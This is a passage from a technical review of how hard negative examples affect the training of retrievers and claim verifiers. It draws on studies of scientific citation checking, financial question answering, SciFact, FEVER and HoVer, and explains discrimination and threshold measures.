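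Atanasova and colleagues caution against comparing this test directly with the annotated one, because this test contains only insufficient evidence. They also note that the borrowed evidence shares words with the claim but may not be similar in meaning, and that their training made such cases easy to detect. As with the hard set in *SIN-Bench*, high accuracy on this test could come from a stricter threshold alone. The annotated test is better evidence that the training helped, because it includes shortened evidence that is still sufficient.

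### Confusable paragraphs from the same paper

A ranker's own mistakes are a better guide to which negatives are hard than shared words are. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HNR-DAC*, used these mistakes to choose negatives for checking scientific citations. Given a claim and the full text of the cited paper, their system must find the relevant paragraphs and decide whether the paper supports the claim, the claim goes further than the paper does, the two share only a topic, or the paper is irrelevant to the claim.

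They trained the ranker in three steps:

1. An existing ranker scores every paragraph of the cited paper against the claim.
2. The program removes the paragraphs that annotators marked as evidence and keeps the highest-scoring 5, 10 or 15 of the rest. These are the paragraphs that the ranker is most likely to mistake for evidence.
3. The ranker trains on groups that each contain one evidence paragraph and the selected negatives, with the softmax loss from the worked example.

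For comparison, they trained the same ranker with randomly chosen paragraphs from the cited paper as negatives. Mined negatives gave higher first-rank accuracy, the share of claims for which an evidence paragraph ranked first. The gain over random negatives was 26.3 points with five negatives per group and 30.2 points with 15, or 47 and 54 of the 179 test claims that had evidence.

These gains are far larger than the two-point difference that Zhang and colleagues found for ordinary search, although the measures differ. The gains are probably larger because ordinary search mostly requires separating relevant passages from unrelated ones, which a ranker can learn from random negatives. Nearly every paragraph of a scientific paper is on topic, so the ranker has to learn finer distinctions.

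This training improves the ranker, but a ranker doesn't decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The softmax loss needs a real evidence paragraph in every group, so Wang and colleagues left out the 344 of 1,945 training claims that were labeled irrelevant. The loss also depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in a group doesn't change it. The ranker therefore learns which paragraph is best, but it gets no training signal about how high a score must be before a paragraph counts as support.

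A separate verifier makes that decision. The standard system trains it on the annotators' evidence. Wang and colleagues instead trained it on whichever paragraph the ranker put first, including for irrelevant claims. This gives the verifier hard negatives too, since the top paragraph for an irrelevant claim is the one that looks most like evidence. The table shows the results on 217 claims. An answer counts as fully correct if the label is right and the top three paragraphs include real evidence. For an irrelevant claim, the system must return no evidence.

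| Ranker | Verifier trained on | Label score (macro-F1) | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Annotators' evidence | 79.9 | 82.0% |
| Hard negatives | Annotators' evidence | 87.1 | 88.0% |
| Standard | Ranker's top paragraph | 96.4 | 93.1% |
| Hard negatives | Ranker's top paragraph | 95.8 | 94.5% |

Changing the verifier's training data helped more than improving the ranker. Once the verifier had trained on retrieved paragraphs, the better ranker added only three fully correct answers and slightly lowered the label score. Ranking can therefore improve a lot while verdicts barely improve, so researchers need to test the verifier itself, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) does.

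On the competition's hidden test, the full system kept a label score of 93.1, but only 70.2% of its answers were fully correct. The ranker's ability to find the annotators' evidence apparently transferred to new papers less well than the verifier's ability to choose a label.

### Four kinds of near miss in financial reports

Mining by score finds confusable passages without identifying what makes them confusable. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, instead chose negatives by how they differed from the correct passage. For each question about a company's accounts, a program identified the metric, the company or unit, and the period in the correct passage. A passage was a negative if it matched two of these and differed in the third. Some negatives also had the wrong level of detail, such as revenue for one business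 segment instead of the whole company.

This produced 26,879 pairs of questions and negatives. Shu and colleagues then removed one type of negative at a time and retrained the retriever. When trained on all the types, the retriever had a recall of 82.3%, the share of correct passages that appeared in its top five results.

| Type removed | Example of the error | Share of negatives | Recall lost, in points |
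|---|---|---|---|
| Metric swap | Cost of revenue instead of revenue | 29.5% | 4.8 |
| Wrong period | 2019 instead of 2020 | 38.2% | 3.2 |
| Wrong level of detail | One segment instead of the whole company | 11.2% | 2.2 |
| Entity swap | A subsidiary instead of its parent company | 21.1% | 1.5 |

Removing the entity swaps reduced performance the least, even though they were almost twice as common as negatives with the wrong level of detail. Perhaps the original retriever could already distinguish companies by name fairly well, while "revenue" and "cost of revenue" look much more alike.

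Verifiers may still need entity swaps, because recall measures only whether the correct passage is among the top five. A retriever can score perfectly while its other four results are about the wrong company, and the verifier then has to reject them. The differences between the types are also fairly small, and the paper gives no margin of error for them.

The total benefit of hard negatives is also uncertain. Shu and colleagues report that hard negatives raised recall by 9.7 points. But their recall figure for "no hard negatives", 72.6%, is the same as that of the original retriever, which had no financial training. The gain therefore seems to combine the effects of hard negatives and of training on financial questions.

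### Negatives that are really evidence

The main risk of mining is that a passage chosen as a negative may be relevant. Annotators rarely read a whole collection, so most passages have no label, and developers usually treat unlabeled passages as negatives. Retrieval papers call a relevant passage mislabeled this way a "false negative", but "mislabeled negative" is clearer because "false negative" already has two other meanings.

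Mislabeled negatives do the most harm when they look most like evidence. If the passage scoring 1.5 in the worked example is mislabeled and supports the claim, training pushes its score down with a weight of 0.376. *SimANS* (2022) explains that this works against what the model learns from correctly labeled evidence, because training pushes the scores of similar passages in opposite directions. The problem also grows as the ranker improves, because more of its top-scoring unlabeled passages are likely to be relevant.

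*Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) reports a query with unusually complete labels for which 45 of the top 50 passages from a search were relevant. Training data of this kind usually has one labeled passage per query, and at most four. Most negatives taken from the top of that list would have been mislabeled, although a single query can't show how common this is.

*Entities as Retrieval Signals* (Chatterjee, 2026) trained a model to choose the people, places and other entities that would help find relevant articles for a query. In one collection of news articles, an average of 48.5% of the hard negatives for one query were relevant to some other query. This figure does not measure the problem discussed above, though Chatterjee describes this part of the training data as contaminated.

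The overlap shows that the same entities recur across news topics, so it is difficult to find negatives that are irrelevant to every query. It doesn't show that any of them were mislabeled for their own query. The entity "Motor Fuel Tax" can be relevant to a query about gasoline taxes and a good negative for one about bear attacks. Such reuse may even help, because it prevents the model from learning that an entity is always right or always wrong. The overlap was 84.2% for randomly chosen negatives, so if it measured mislabeling, random negatives would be mislabeled far more often than hard ones, which is implausible. The overlap also concerns entities, so it can't be used as an error rate for passages.

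One way to avoid mislabeled negatives is to check each candidate before using it, as *Cross-Pollination Retrieval* (2026) describes for a collection of scientific papers. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, lists one case in which dealing with mislabeled negatives raised a retriever's score from 81.9 to 84.1. But people can't check every candidate in a large training set, and language models make mistakes too. In one example from *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025), GPT-4o judged passages for a query about which of two publications, *Latin Mass* or *Saveur*, is a food magazine. It marked passages about other food magazines as relevant, apparently because they matched the topic.

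Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, use a language model to sort the candidates more finely. It first copies a sentence or phrase from each passage that answers the query at least partly, or reports that there is none. It then ranks these snippets by how well they answer the query. The program treats each candidate in one of three ways:

- If its snippet ranks above the one from the labeled evidence, the passage becomes an additional positive.
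- If its snippet ranks lower, the program discards the passage as ambiguous.
- If it has no snippet, the passage stays as a negative.

Rankers trained on data cleaned this way did better when the program both added positives and discarded ambiguous passages than when it did only one. However, the ranking prompt has the model first work out the likely answer from its own knowledge. This could favor passages that agree with that answer, much as prior knowledge led to errors by the judges in the swapped-reference tests.

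The method would also need changes before a developer used it to train a verifier. It discards lower-ranked passages that contain a partial answer, because they are ambiguous for a ranker. But a passage that establishes only part of a claim is a valid hard negative for a verifier, and discarding such passages would remove many of the hardest cases.

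## What each kind of negative example teaches a verifier

A fair comparison of different kinds of negatives should change only the negatives, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* comes closest to this. The researchers trained the same verifiers on the same claims and labels, varying only the evidence attached to claims labeled "not enough information" (NEI). In the main tests, small verifiers trained on the easiest negatives never recognized when on-topic evidence was insufficient. A larger language model could do this before training but almost completely lost the ability after training on empty placeholders.

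### Why NEI claims need made-up evidence

FEVER has no annotated evidence for NEI claims, so anyone who trains a verifier on it has to supply some.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) compared two models trained with different evidence for claims labelled "not enough info" (NEI). One was trained on random Wikipedia sentences, and the other on sentences from the page that a search ranked closest to the claim. When the models were given the evidence and didn't have to retrieve it, the one trained on random sentences looked better, with 88.0% accuracy compared with 80.8%.

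The order reversed when a search had to find the evidence. The model trained on nearby sentences was right on 32.6% of claims, and the model trained on random sentences on 23.5%, when a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" counted only if the search had also found the right sentences. The model trained on random sentences often mistook related but uninformative text for support or refutation.

The two models were much closer, at 52.1% and 50.4%, when only the label counted. A correct NEI verdict needs no evidence, so the stricter count favors a model that gets many of those right. The model trained on random sentences apparently closed some of the gap with correct "supported" and "refuted" verdicts that lacked the right evidence.

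### Five kinds of insufficient evidence

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* extends this comparison to five kinds of negatives, mainly on SciFact. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, built that dataset from citation sentences in scientific papers. Annotators rewrote these sentences as 1,409 claims, each about a single finding. Other annotators then read the abstract of each cited paper and labeled it as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither. If the abstract supported or refuted the claim, they also marked the rationale, a minimal set of sentences from which an expert could reasonably infer the verdict.

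In SciFact, only 63% of the cited abstracts supported or refuted their claim. The rest were usually on the same subject as the claim, so the dataset is a good source of hard negatives.

The table shows the five kinds of negative example, with real evidence in the last row for comparison. Tokens are words or parts of words. Several of the averages are calculated from figures reported for whole test sets.

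| Kind | Evidence given to the verifier | Average length, in tokens | Claim's words found in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | A fixed marker or an empty field | 2 | 0.5% |
| Position-biased | Text from a predictable place in a document, outside the rationale | 22 | 17% |
| Random | Text about something unrelated | 182 | 9% |
| Near miss | Text from a keyword search that shares many words with the claim but doesn't settle it | 225 | 54% |
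| Cited but not supporting | Text from a cited paper, outside the rationale | 212 | 43% |
| Real evidence | Text that supports or refutes the claim | 266 | 67% |

Each kind of negative example has its own test set of 177 examples, with 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI. Only the evidence for the 61 NEI examples differs between sets. All versions of a claim are in either the training data or the test data, never both, so a verifier can't succeed by remembering a claim.

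### Checking the hard negatives by hand

To find mislabeled negatives, two annotators judged 250 of the near misses and cited passages without seeing the intended labels, the models' verdicts or how the researchers had made each example. Of these, 27 (10.8%) were not valid negatives, because 14 supported the claim and 13 refuted it. The annotators agreed on the label for 94.4% of the examples before discussing their disagreements.

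If the training data had the same error rate, about one hard negative in nine was mislabeled, and half of those trained the verifier to reject real support. The training data's actual rate could differ, because the researchers chose the 250 examples for difficulty, not to be representative.

Of the 223 valid negatives, 195 were hard, meaning that the evidence was related to the claim. Most of the others were off topic. Only 54 of the hard negatives were in the test set, and they are the best test in the study because people confirmed that the right answer is NEI. The sample is large enough to reveal big differences between verifiers but not small ones. It also can't show which kinds of insufficiency are hardest, partly because the annotators often disagreed about the kind.

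### Small verifiers trained on one kind of negative

The table shows how the main verifier, a small classifier called DeBERTa, performed after training on each kind of negative. NEI-F1 is the F1 score for the NEI label alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two columns cover the 54 human-checked cases, and the remaining errors on those cases are verdicts of "refuted".

| Training negatives | NEI-F1, same kind | NEI-F1, near misses | NEI-F1, cited passages | Hard cases recognized | False acceptances |
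|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0% | 87.0% |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.0% | 90.7% |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 21.6% | 57.4% |
| Near miss | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 69.1% | 14.2% |
| Cited but not supporting | 0.578 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 67.9% | 7.4% |

A perfect score on placeholders did not indicate how the verifier would handle related evidence. The researchers repeated the placeholder training with two other small models, RoBERTa and SciBERT, and ran each of the three models five times with different random starting conditions. All 15 runs scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both near misses and cited passages.

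The paper's description of these failures as high-confidence errors is only partly right. On the 54 hard cases, the placeholder-trained DeBERTa gave NEI an average probability of just 0.013, so it had high confidence that the evidence settled the claim. But it split the remaining probability almost evenly between "supported" (0.540) and "refuted" (0.448).

Training on hard negatives greatly reduced false acceptances, but the verifiers were still not good. A verifier that answered NEI to everything would recognize all 54 hard cases and have an NEI-F1 of 0.51 on any of the five test sets. The DeBERTa trained on cited passages did only slightly better, scoring 0.578 on the test set with the same kind of negatives.

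That verifier also did worse on claims that the evidence settled. The mean F1 score for "supported" and "refuted" can be calculated from the reported averages. On the placeholder test set, where the NEI cases are trivial, it was about 0.33 after training on cited passages, 0.48 after training on near misses, 0.53 after placeholder training, and 0.58 after random training. So at least some of the improvement on hard cases came from a greater tendency to answer NEI.

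SciBERT, which is designed for scientific text, performed better. It recognized 83.8% of the hard cases after training on near misses and 87.5% after training on cited passages. Training on random text raised its recall to only 9.9%, so both SciBERT and DeBERTa showed a large gap between easy and hard negatives.

### Short evidence as a clue to the label

Differences in length probably explain much of the failure of verifiers trained on placeholders or position-biased passages. Real evidence in these datasets averages 266 tokens, while placeholders average two and position-biased passages about 22. A verifier could therefore score almost perfectly in training by treating short evidence as insufficient, without comparing it with the claim. That rule would fail on near misses and cited passages, which are nearly as long as real evidence.

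The scores fit this explanation. The DeBERTa trained only on empty placeholders had an NEI-F1 of 0.947 on position-biased passages, even though these contain real scientific text. Random passages are long, so a verifier trained on them has to rely on a different clue, such as how few words they share with the claim. That clue also works for placeholders, and the DeBERTa trained on random passages scored 0.995 on them.

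In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) found the same problem in an earlier set of SciFact examples with evidence removed or replaced. A simple classifier that used only length scored 1.21 times as high as their own system, and one that used only word overlap scored 1.41 times as high. They kept SciFact in that study only as a cautionary example.

Length also complicates the most carefully controlled test in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*. The researchers paired each of 114 claims with its real evidence and then with insufficient evidence from the same document. One claim is that removing a chemical mark called H3K9me3 makes reprogramming cloned human cells more efficient. The insufficient evidence for it is a statement that faulty reprogramming can cause defects in cloned embryos, which is on topic but doesn't mention removing the mark. Two annotators confirmed that the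 evidence was insufficient in all 114 pairs.

But the insufficient passages average only 24 tokens, and this reverses the earlier results:

| DeBERTa's training negatives | Insufficient passages recognized, in the 114 pairs | Hard cases recognized, of the 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Position-biased | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Random | 94.7% | 21.6% |
| Near miss | 66.1% | 69.1% |
| Cited but not supporting | 98.8% | 67.9% |

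Placeholder training probably taught these verifiers to reject short text. If it had taught them to recognize insufficiency, it would be strange for them to do so in one set of related evidence and not at all in the other. Results on the other half of each pair, the real evidence, also support this explanation. After position-biased training, SciBERT and RoBERTa recognized all the insufficient passages but gave the right verdict on the real evidence less than 1% of the time, because they were answering NEI to both.

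The paper also reports that swapping in insufficient evidence lowers a verifier's confidence in the original "supported" or "refuted" label. For DeBERTa, the average drop in probability was small, between 0.017 and 0.124, and the two verifiers trained on hard negatives had the smallest drops. A better measure is how often a verifier gets both halves of a pair right. SciBERT did so in at most 36.5% of pairs and RoBERTa in at most 13.7%, whichever negatives they had trained on.

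### A language model that could already do the task

The small models had to learn the NEI label from scratch, so the researchers couldn't use them to measure what hard negatives add to a verifier that can already do the task. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general seven-billion-parameter language model, instead. They tested it without further training and after each of three kinds of training, with five runs of each kind. The training adjusted a small set of added weights, not the original ones.

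Every version trained on 831 examples, made up of the same 343 supported and 194 refuted claims plus 294 NEI claims whose evidence differed between versions. In the placeholder version, that evidence was all placeholders. In the hard mixture, about half was near misses and half was cited passages. The balanced mixture used similar numbers of all five kinds of evidence.

| Training | NEI-F1, placeholders | NEI-F1, near misses and cited passages | Hard cases recognized, of 54 | F1, refuted claims | Both halves right, in the 114 pairs |
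|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% | 0.532 | 53.5% |
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% | 0.645 | 12.6% |
| Hard mixture | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% | 0.784 | 65.3% |
| Balanced mixture | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% | 0.795 | 65.4% |

Untrained Qwen recognized 52 of the 54 hard cases. The five versions trained on placeholders together recognized about three out of 270. They also got worse at recognizing random and position-biased evidence, so training had replaced a general ability with a rule that worked for little besides placeholders.

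Recall on the hard cases fell from 96.3% before training to 90.0% with the hard mixture and 85.6% with the balanced one. But the untrained figure was high partly because Qwen overused the NEI label. It answered NEI on 45.3% of the main test examples, when the correct share was 34.5%, and "refuted" on only 9.3%, when the correct share was 22.6%.

The reported scores are detailed enough to reconstruct roughly what changed. The five test sets contain 580 supported or refuted examples and 305 NEI examples, for a total of 885.

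| | Untrained | Balanced mixture |
|---|---|---|
| NEI examples recognized, of 305 | 291 | 274 |
| Supported or refuted examples wrongly called NEI, of 580 | 110 | 30 |
| Refuted examples recognized, of 200 | 75 | 159 |

After training on the balanced mixture, Qwen gave about 17 fewer correct NEI verdicts and about 80 fewer wrong ones. Training therefore made the model less likely to answer NEI and much better at telling the three labels apart. Its score on the strict test of the 114 pairs also rose by about 12 points. A verifier that always answers NEI would score zero on that test. These pairs have the length problem described above, but it can't explain this gain, since a verifier that rejected short text would have failed on one half or the other.

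The same reconstruction shows that untrained Qwen wrongly accepted about 82 of the 885 examples, and at least 68 of these were refuted claims. Qwen accepted a third or more of the refuted claims but no more than 5% of those with insufficient evidence. The study had set out to find a different weakness. Models showed the opposite pattern on PARCEL's legal claims, where they were more likely to accept a claim that the decision didn't mention than one it contradicted.

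Scientific contradictions may be harder to spot. In one example from Wadden and colleagues, the claim is that a protein makes tumors less aggressive, but the abstract reports that tumors progress less when the protein is removed. No sentence in the abstract directly denies the claim, so a verifier has to infer that the protein promotes tumors.

Hard negatives may explain only part of the improvement on refuted claims. F1 on those claims rose from 0.532 to 0.645 even with placeholder training, probably because every version trained on the same 194 refuted examples. The further rise to 0.784 or 0.795 with hard negatives may come partly from the NEI test cases. Wrongly labeling these cases refuted lowers F1 for that label, and the placeholder-trained versions labeled nearly all the hard ones either supported or refuted. The estimate also appears to rest on only 40 distinct refuted claims, repeated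 in each test set to make 200 examples.

Qwen is the only model of its type in the study, and it is much smaller than the leading commercial models. The researchers had also planned to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its verdicts changed too much when they reordered the three labels. Larger models might lose less from poor negatives or recover from them more easily.

### Why the balanced mixture beat hard negatives in DeBERTa

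DeBERTa was also trained on mixtures, and here the balanced mixture was clearly the best. The first five columns show NEI-F1 on each kind of test evidence.

| Training mixture | Placeholder | Position-biased | Random | Near miss | Cited | Hard cases recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 17.8% |
| Hard | 0.754 | 0.729 | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 77.0% |
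| Balanced | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 91.5% |

Adding easy negatives to the hard ones raised recall on the hard cases from 77.0% to 91.5%, which is surprising because easy negatives alone taught so little. The balanced verifier wasn't just more inclined to answer NEI. If both verifiers recognized every placeholder, their scores on that test set would mean that the verifier trained on the hard mixture wrongly answered NEI for about 40 of the 116 supported and refuted claims, and the balanced verifier for about 13.

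The study doesn't test the reason. One possibility is that the verifier has to compare the claim with the evidence because no single clue, such as length or shared words, identifies all five kinds of negatives. Another is that easy examples help a small model learn what the NEI label means before applying it to difficult cases.

The amount of training is the explanation that fits the evidence best. The researchers made the mixtures for DeBERTa by combining the separate training sets. If they kept all the examples, the balanced mixture had five sets and the hard mixture only two, so the balanced mixture also had more supported and refuted claims. DeBERTa probably needed these extra examples, because after training on near misses alone, its average probabilities on the hard cases were 0.40 for NEI, 0.32 for "supported" and 0.28 for "refuted", which is not far from guessing.

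Wadden and colleagues found something similar when they built SciFact. Training a small model on FEVER before SciFact raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 81.9%. In 36 of the 44 cases this corrected, the model trained on SciFact alone had answered "not enough information" (NEI). A small model with too little training seems to default to that label, and more examples help even when they come from another subject.

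The amount of training can't be the only factor, because the easy mixture combined three sets and still failed on the hard cases. But when the researchers made the mixtures equal in size for Qwen, the balanced one no longer had an advantage on hard evidence, scoring 0.817 on near misses and cited passages compared with 0.834 for the hard mixture. Qwen is a different kind of model and started with much more ability, so variety may still have helped DeBERTa. Training DeBERTa on mixtures of equal size would show whether it did.

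Another possible reason to include easy negatives is that Qwen did better on them with the balanced mixture. Its NEI-F1, averaged over the three easy kinds, was 0.953, compared with 0.916 with the hard mixture. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a verifier that helps choose between candidate answers to geometry problems. Training on hard problems alone did about as well on hard problems as training on a mixture, but it lowered performance on easier ones. The comparison is loose because hard problems are not the same as hard negatives.

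The Qwen results also suggest that a developer doesn't need to make every negative hard. Only 110 of the 294 negatives in the balanced mixture were hard (near misses or cited passages), yet the verifier trained on it did nearly as well on hard evidence as the one trained on 294 hard negatives. Since hard negatives need checking by hand, using fewer of them could save a lot of work.

### Tests on other datasets

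Nearly all of these results come from biomedical claims, but two smaller tests on claims about general topics reproduced the failure after placeholder training.

The FEVER test used a simple classifier based on word counts. After placeholder training, its NEI-F1 was 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both near misses and random text. However, this test provides no evidence that hard negatives are better than random text, because the classifier scored 0.373 on near misses after training on near misses and 0.414 after training on random text. Word counts are probably too crude to distinguish real support from a near miss, whatever the training data.

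The other test covers incomplete evidence. It uses HoVer, a dataset of claims that each require facts from several articles (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020). The researchers removed one required fact, so the remaining evidence established only part of the claim. For the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in two named rugby competitions, a placeholder-trained verifier still gave "supported" a probability of 0.98 with a required fact missing.

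Verifiers trained on evidence with missing facts also learned to recognize when the evidence was missing entirely, but verifiers trained on placeholders did not learn to recognize missing facts. Over the whole test, the placeholder-trained verifiers accepted 43.1% of the claims with a missing fact and never answered NEI. The verifiers trained on missing facts accepted 9.7% of these claims and answered NEI for 75.6%. They also recognized every placeholder, although they had not trained on any.

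Nobody checked by hand whether the shortened evidence in this test was insufficient. The line between "refuted" and NEI is also unreliable for such claims. When Jiang and colleagues had another annotator label 100 of them, only 63% of the labels matched the majority's. One claim was that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the evidence was about a film by an English director. Bale could have made another film that year, so the evidence doesn't refute the claim, although it appears to. Agreement rose to 90% when they merged the two labels into "not supported", so the drop in false acceptances is more trustworthy than the scores for NEI alone.

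Researchers constructed the insufficient evidence in all these tests, so a verifier that does well on them may not do as well on the errors that language models make in practice. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu and colleagues trained a verifier on questions whose evidence they had made incomplete, irrelevant or contradictory. On new examples of the same kinds, its macro-F1 was 0.91 and GPT-4o's was 0.73. On HaluBench, a collection of answers labeled for hallucinations, the verifier's F1 for detecting unsupported answers was 0.33 without further training, and GPT-4o's was 0.74. HaluBench's answers also differ from the training examples in subject matter and style, so the constructed negatives may not be the only cause of the reversal.

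## Whether harder negatives sharpen judgement or make the verifier stricter

A verifier trained on hard negatives usually accepts fewer unsupported claims than before, but better discrimination and a stricter threshold can each cause this. Experiments that distinguish the two have found both outcomes. Harder negatives made an image verifier stricter without improving its discrimination, but they clearly improved a model that compares answers.

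### Measuring discrimination and the threshold separately

Let H be a verifier's recall on unsupported claims and F its false-rejection rate. The measure of discrimination used earlier, d′, then has a companion, c, that describes the threshold:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

As before, z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. The value of c is positive for a lenient verifier, negative for a strict one, and 0 if the verifier makes both kinds of error at the same rate.

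To see why these formulas work, suppose that the support scores of supported claims follow a bell curve centered on 0, and the scores of unsupported claims follow an equally wide curve centered on −d′, with distances in standard deviations. The verifier flags every claim that scores below a threshold t, so z(F) = t and z(H) = t + d′. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, so moving the threshold doesn't change it. The second formula then gives c = −(t + d′/2), which is how far the threshold lies below the midpoint between the two curves.

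The invented verifier that checked 1,000 claims had an H of 0.40 and an F of 0.05. Suppose training on hard negatives raises H to 0.70. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Before training | Stricter threshold | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| c | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Unsupported claims flagged, of 100 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
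| Supported claims flagged, of 900 | 45 | 171 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 29% | 61% |

Counting only false acceptances would show the same improvement in both cases, from 60 to 30. But the stricter verifier raises 171 false alarms instead of 45, and most of its flags are wrong. The developer could have produced that verifier without any training, by raising the threshold of the old one.

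The value of c can mislead if a study reports it alone. It falls from 0.95 to 0.56 in the last column, although the threshold has not moved relative to the supported claims. It falls because the unsupported claims have moved further away, which shifts the midpoint. It is therefore safer to look at d′ first.

With 100 unsupported and 900 supported claims, each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.15, so a gain of 0.8 is convincing but a gain of 0.2 could easily be chance. Moving the threshold alone also changes d′ a little if the two bell curves have different widths. A full ROC curve doesn't require equal widths, and neither does comparing how many unsupported claims the old and new verifiers catch at the same false-rejection rate.

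### A threshold shift that helped

A change of threshold can help if the verifier started with a poor one. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that thresholds can shift without any training. They asked language models to check solutions to mathematics problems. In some tests, the conversation already contained an exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution.

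That exchange made the models more lenient. Ministral-3-14B flagged 96.9% of the wrong solutions and 69.1% of the right ones before it, and 95.7% and 62.6% after it. By the formulas above, its d′ stayed at about 1.4, while c rose from −1.2 to −1.0. Across three models and five wordings of the instruction, c rose in all 15 combinations. After correction for multiple tests, 13 of these increases remained significant, but none of the changes in d′ did.

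Measuring only false rejections would have made the models' judgment seem better. The new threshold was still an improvement for Ministral, which had been flagging more than two-thirds of the correct solutions. One of the researchers read 50 of these flags and found that 41 were plainly wrong.

Discrimination may still have changed slightly. Mazaheri and Mazaheri point out that the standard error of a change in d′ is twice that of a change in c when the two groups of solutions are independent samples. A gain in d′ therefore has to be twice as large as a change in c for a study of the same size to detect it. Most of their estimates for d′ were slightly positive.

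### Harder negatives for a verifier of image descriptions

Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, found a threshold shift after training on harder negatives. Their software searches an image for an object that matches a description, such as "the person not wearing a helmet". A detector proposes 300 regions of the image, and a small trained network picks one. A verifier then decides whether the image contains the described object, and if it doesn't, the software should return nothing. The image is the evidence, and the claim is that it contains the described object.

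The original training data paired 16,724 descriptions with the right image and 7,276 with an image from another example. These swaps are mostly easy negatives. In a test set made the same way, only a quarter of the swapped images contained an object of the right category, such as a different dog from the one in the description.

Ma and colleagues then retrained the verifier with two kinds of harder negatives, either adding 7,276 of them to the swaps or using them instead:

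- **gRefCOCO negatives** are descriptions from a dataset of that name that match nothing in their image.
- **Same-image negatives** pair a description with the wrong object in the right image.

The table shows how the verifiers did on new gRefCOCO descriptions. The last column gives results from a separate test on swapped images that contain an object of the right category. The d′ values are calculated from the reported rates.

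| Training negatives | Absent objects rejected | Present objects rejected | d′ | Same-category swaps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps | 64.6% | 10.7% | 1.6 | 89.5% |
| Swaps and gRefCOCO | 82.1% | 27.2% | 1.5 | 87.0% |
| gRefCOCO only | 93.1% | 64.6% | 1.1 | 60.1% |
| Swaps and same-image | 57.1% | 19.0% | 1.1 | 75.4% |
| Same-image only | 54.2% | 34.3% | 0.5 | 58.0% |

Adding gRefCOCO negatives to the training raised correct rejections from 64.6% to 82.1%, but it also raised wrong rejections from 10.7% to 27.2%. The verifier's d′ did not improve. Ma and colleagues also conclude that the training made the verifier more likely to reject without making it better at ranking present objects above absent ones.

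A verifier trained on more negatives may learn to reject more, but this is unlikely to be the main reason for the added strictness, even though negatives rose from 30% of the original training data to 47% of the enlarged set. Ma and colleagues chose a new threshold for each version on a test set of ordinary swaps. The strictest version, whose negatives all came from gRefCOCO, also kept the original 30% share.

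The frozen vision-language model that supplied the verifier's input outperformed every trained verifier. When asked directly whether the described object was in the image, it rejected 84.0% of absent objects and 21.0% of present ones. When Ma and colleagues put a tuned threshold on its probability of answering yes, it rejected 62.2% of absent objects and 7.1% of present ones. Its d′ is about 1.8 in both cases, so the two settings illustrate one model at two thresholds.

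Adding same-image negatives to the swaps made the verifier worse on both absent and present objects, and it rejected only 75.4% of same-category swaps, down from 89.5%. This is probably because the verifier barely uses the region it receives. When Ma and colleagues gave it only the vision-language model's internal summary of the image and description, it separated present from absent objects as well as it did with all its inputs. A same-image negative has the same image and description as a positive example and differs only in the region. Hard negatives can only teach a distinction that is present in the input the verifier relies on, and here training may have given opposite labels to examples for which that input was almost identical.

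These results apply only partly to text. A picture of the wrong dog is much like a passage about a namesake, and a text verifier can become too strict in the same way. But the verifier in this experiment is a small network that reads a fixed summary, so training could not recover a detail that the summary left out. A language model that reads the whole passage has more information to learn from. Its task is also harder, because support for a written claim may depend on a date, a condition or a comparison as well as on whether something exists. The experiment is good evidence that harder negatives can shift a verifier's threshold without sharpening its judgement, but we can't infer from it how often this happens with text verifiers.

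### Harder negatives for comparing answers

Hard negatives worked much better in a text experiment by Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They trained an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, to measure whether two answers to a question state the same fact. To detect likely errors by a language model, they have it answer the same question 20 times and use the encoder to compare the answers. Strong disagreement suggests an error.

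General-purpose encoders are bad at distinguishing a correct answer from a copy with only the key fact changed, because they respond to topical relevance. For example, "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" contradict each other but differ by only one word. One encoder gave pairs of this kind an average similarity of 0.91.

Each training example has two correct answers to a question, a and p, and one negative, n. The loss is:

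L = max(0, sim(a, n) − sim(a, p) + 0.2)

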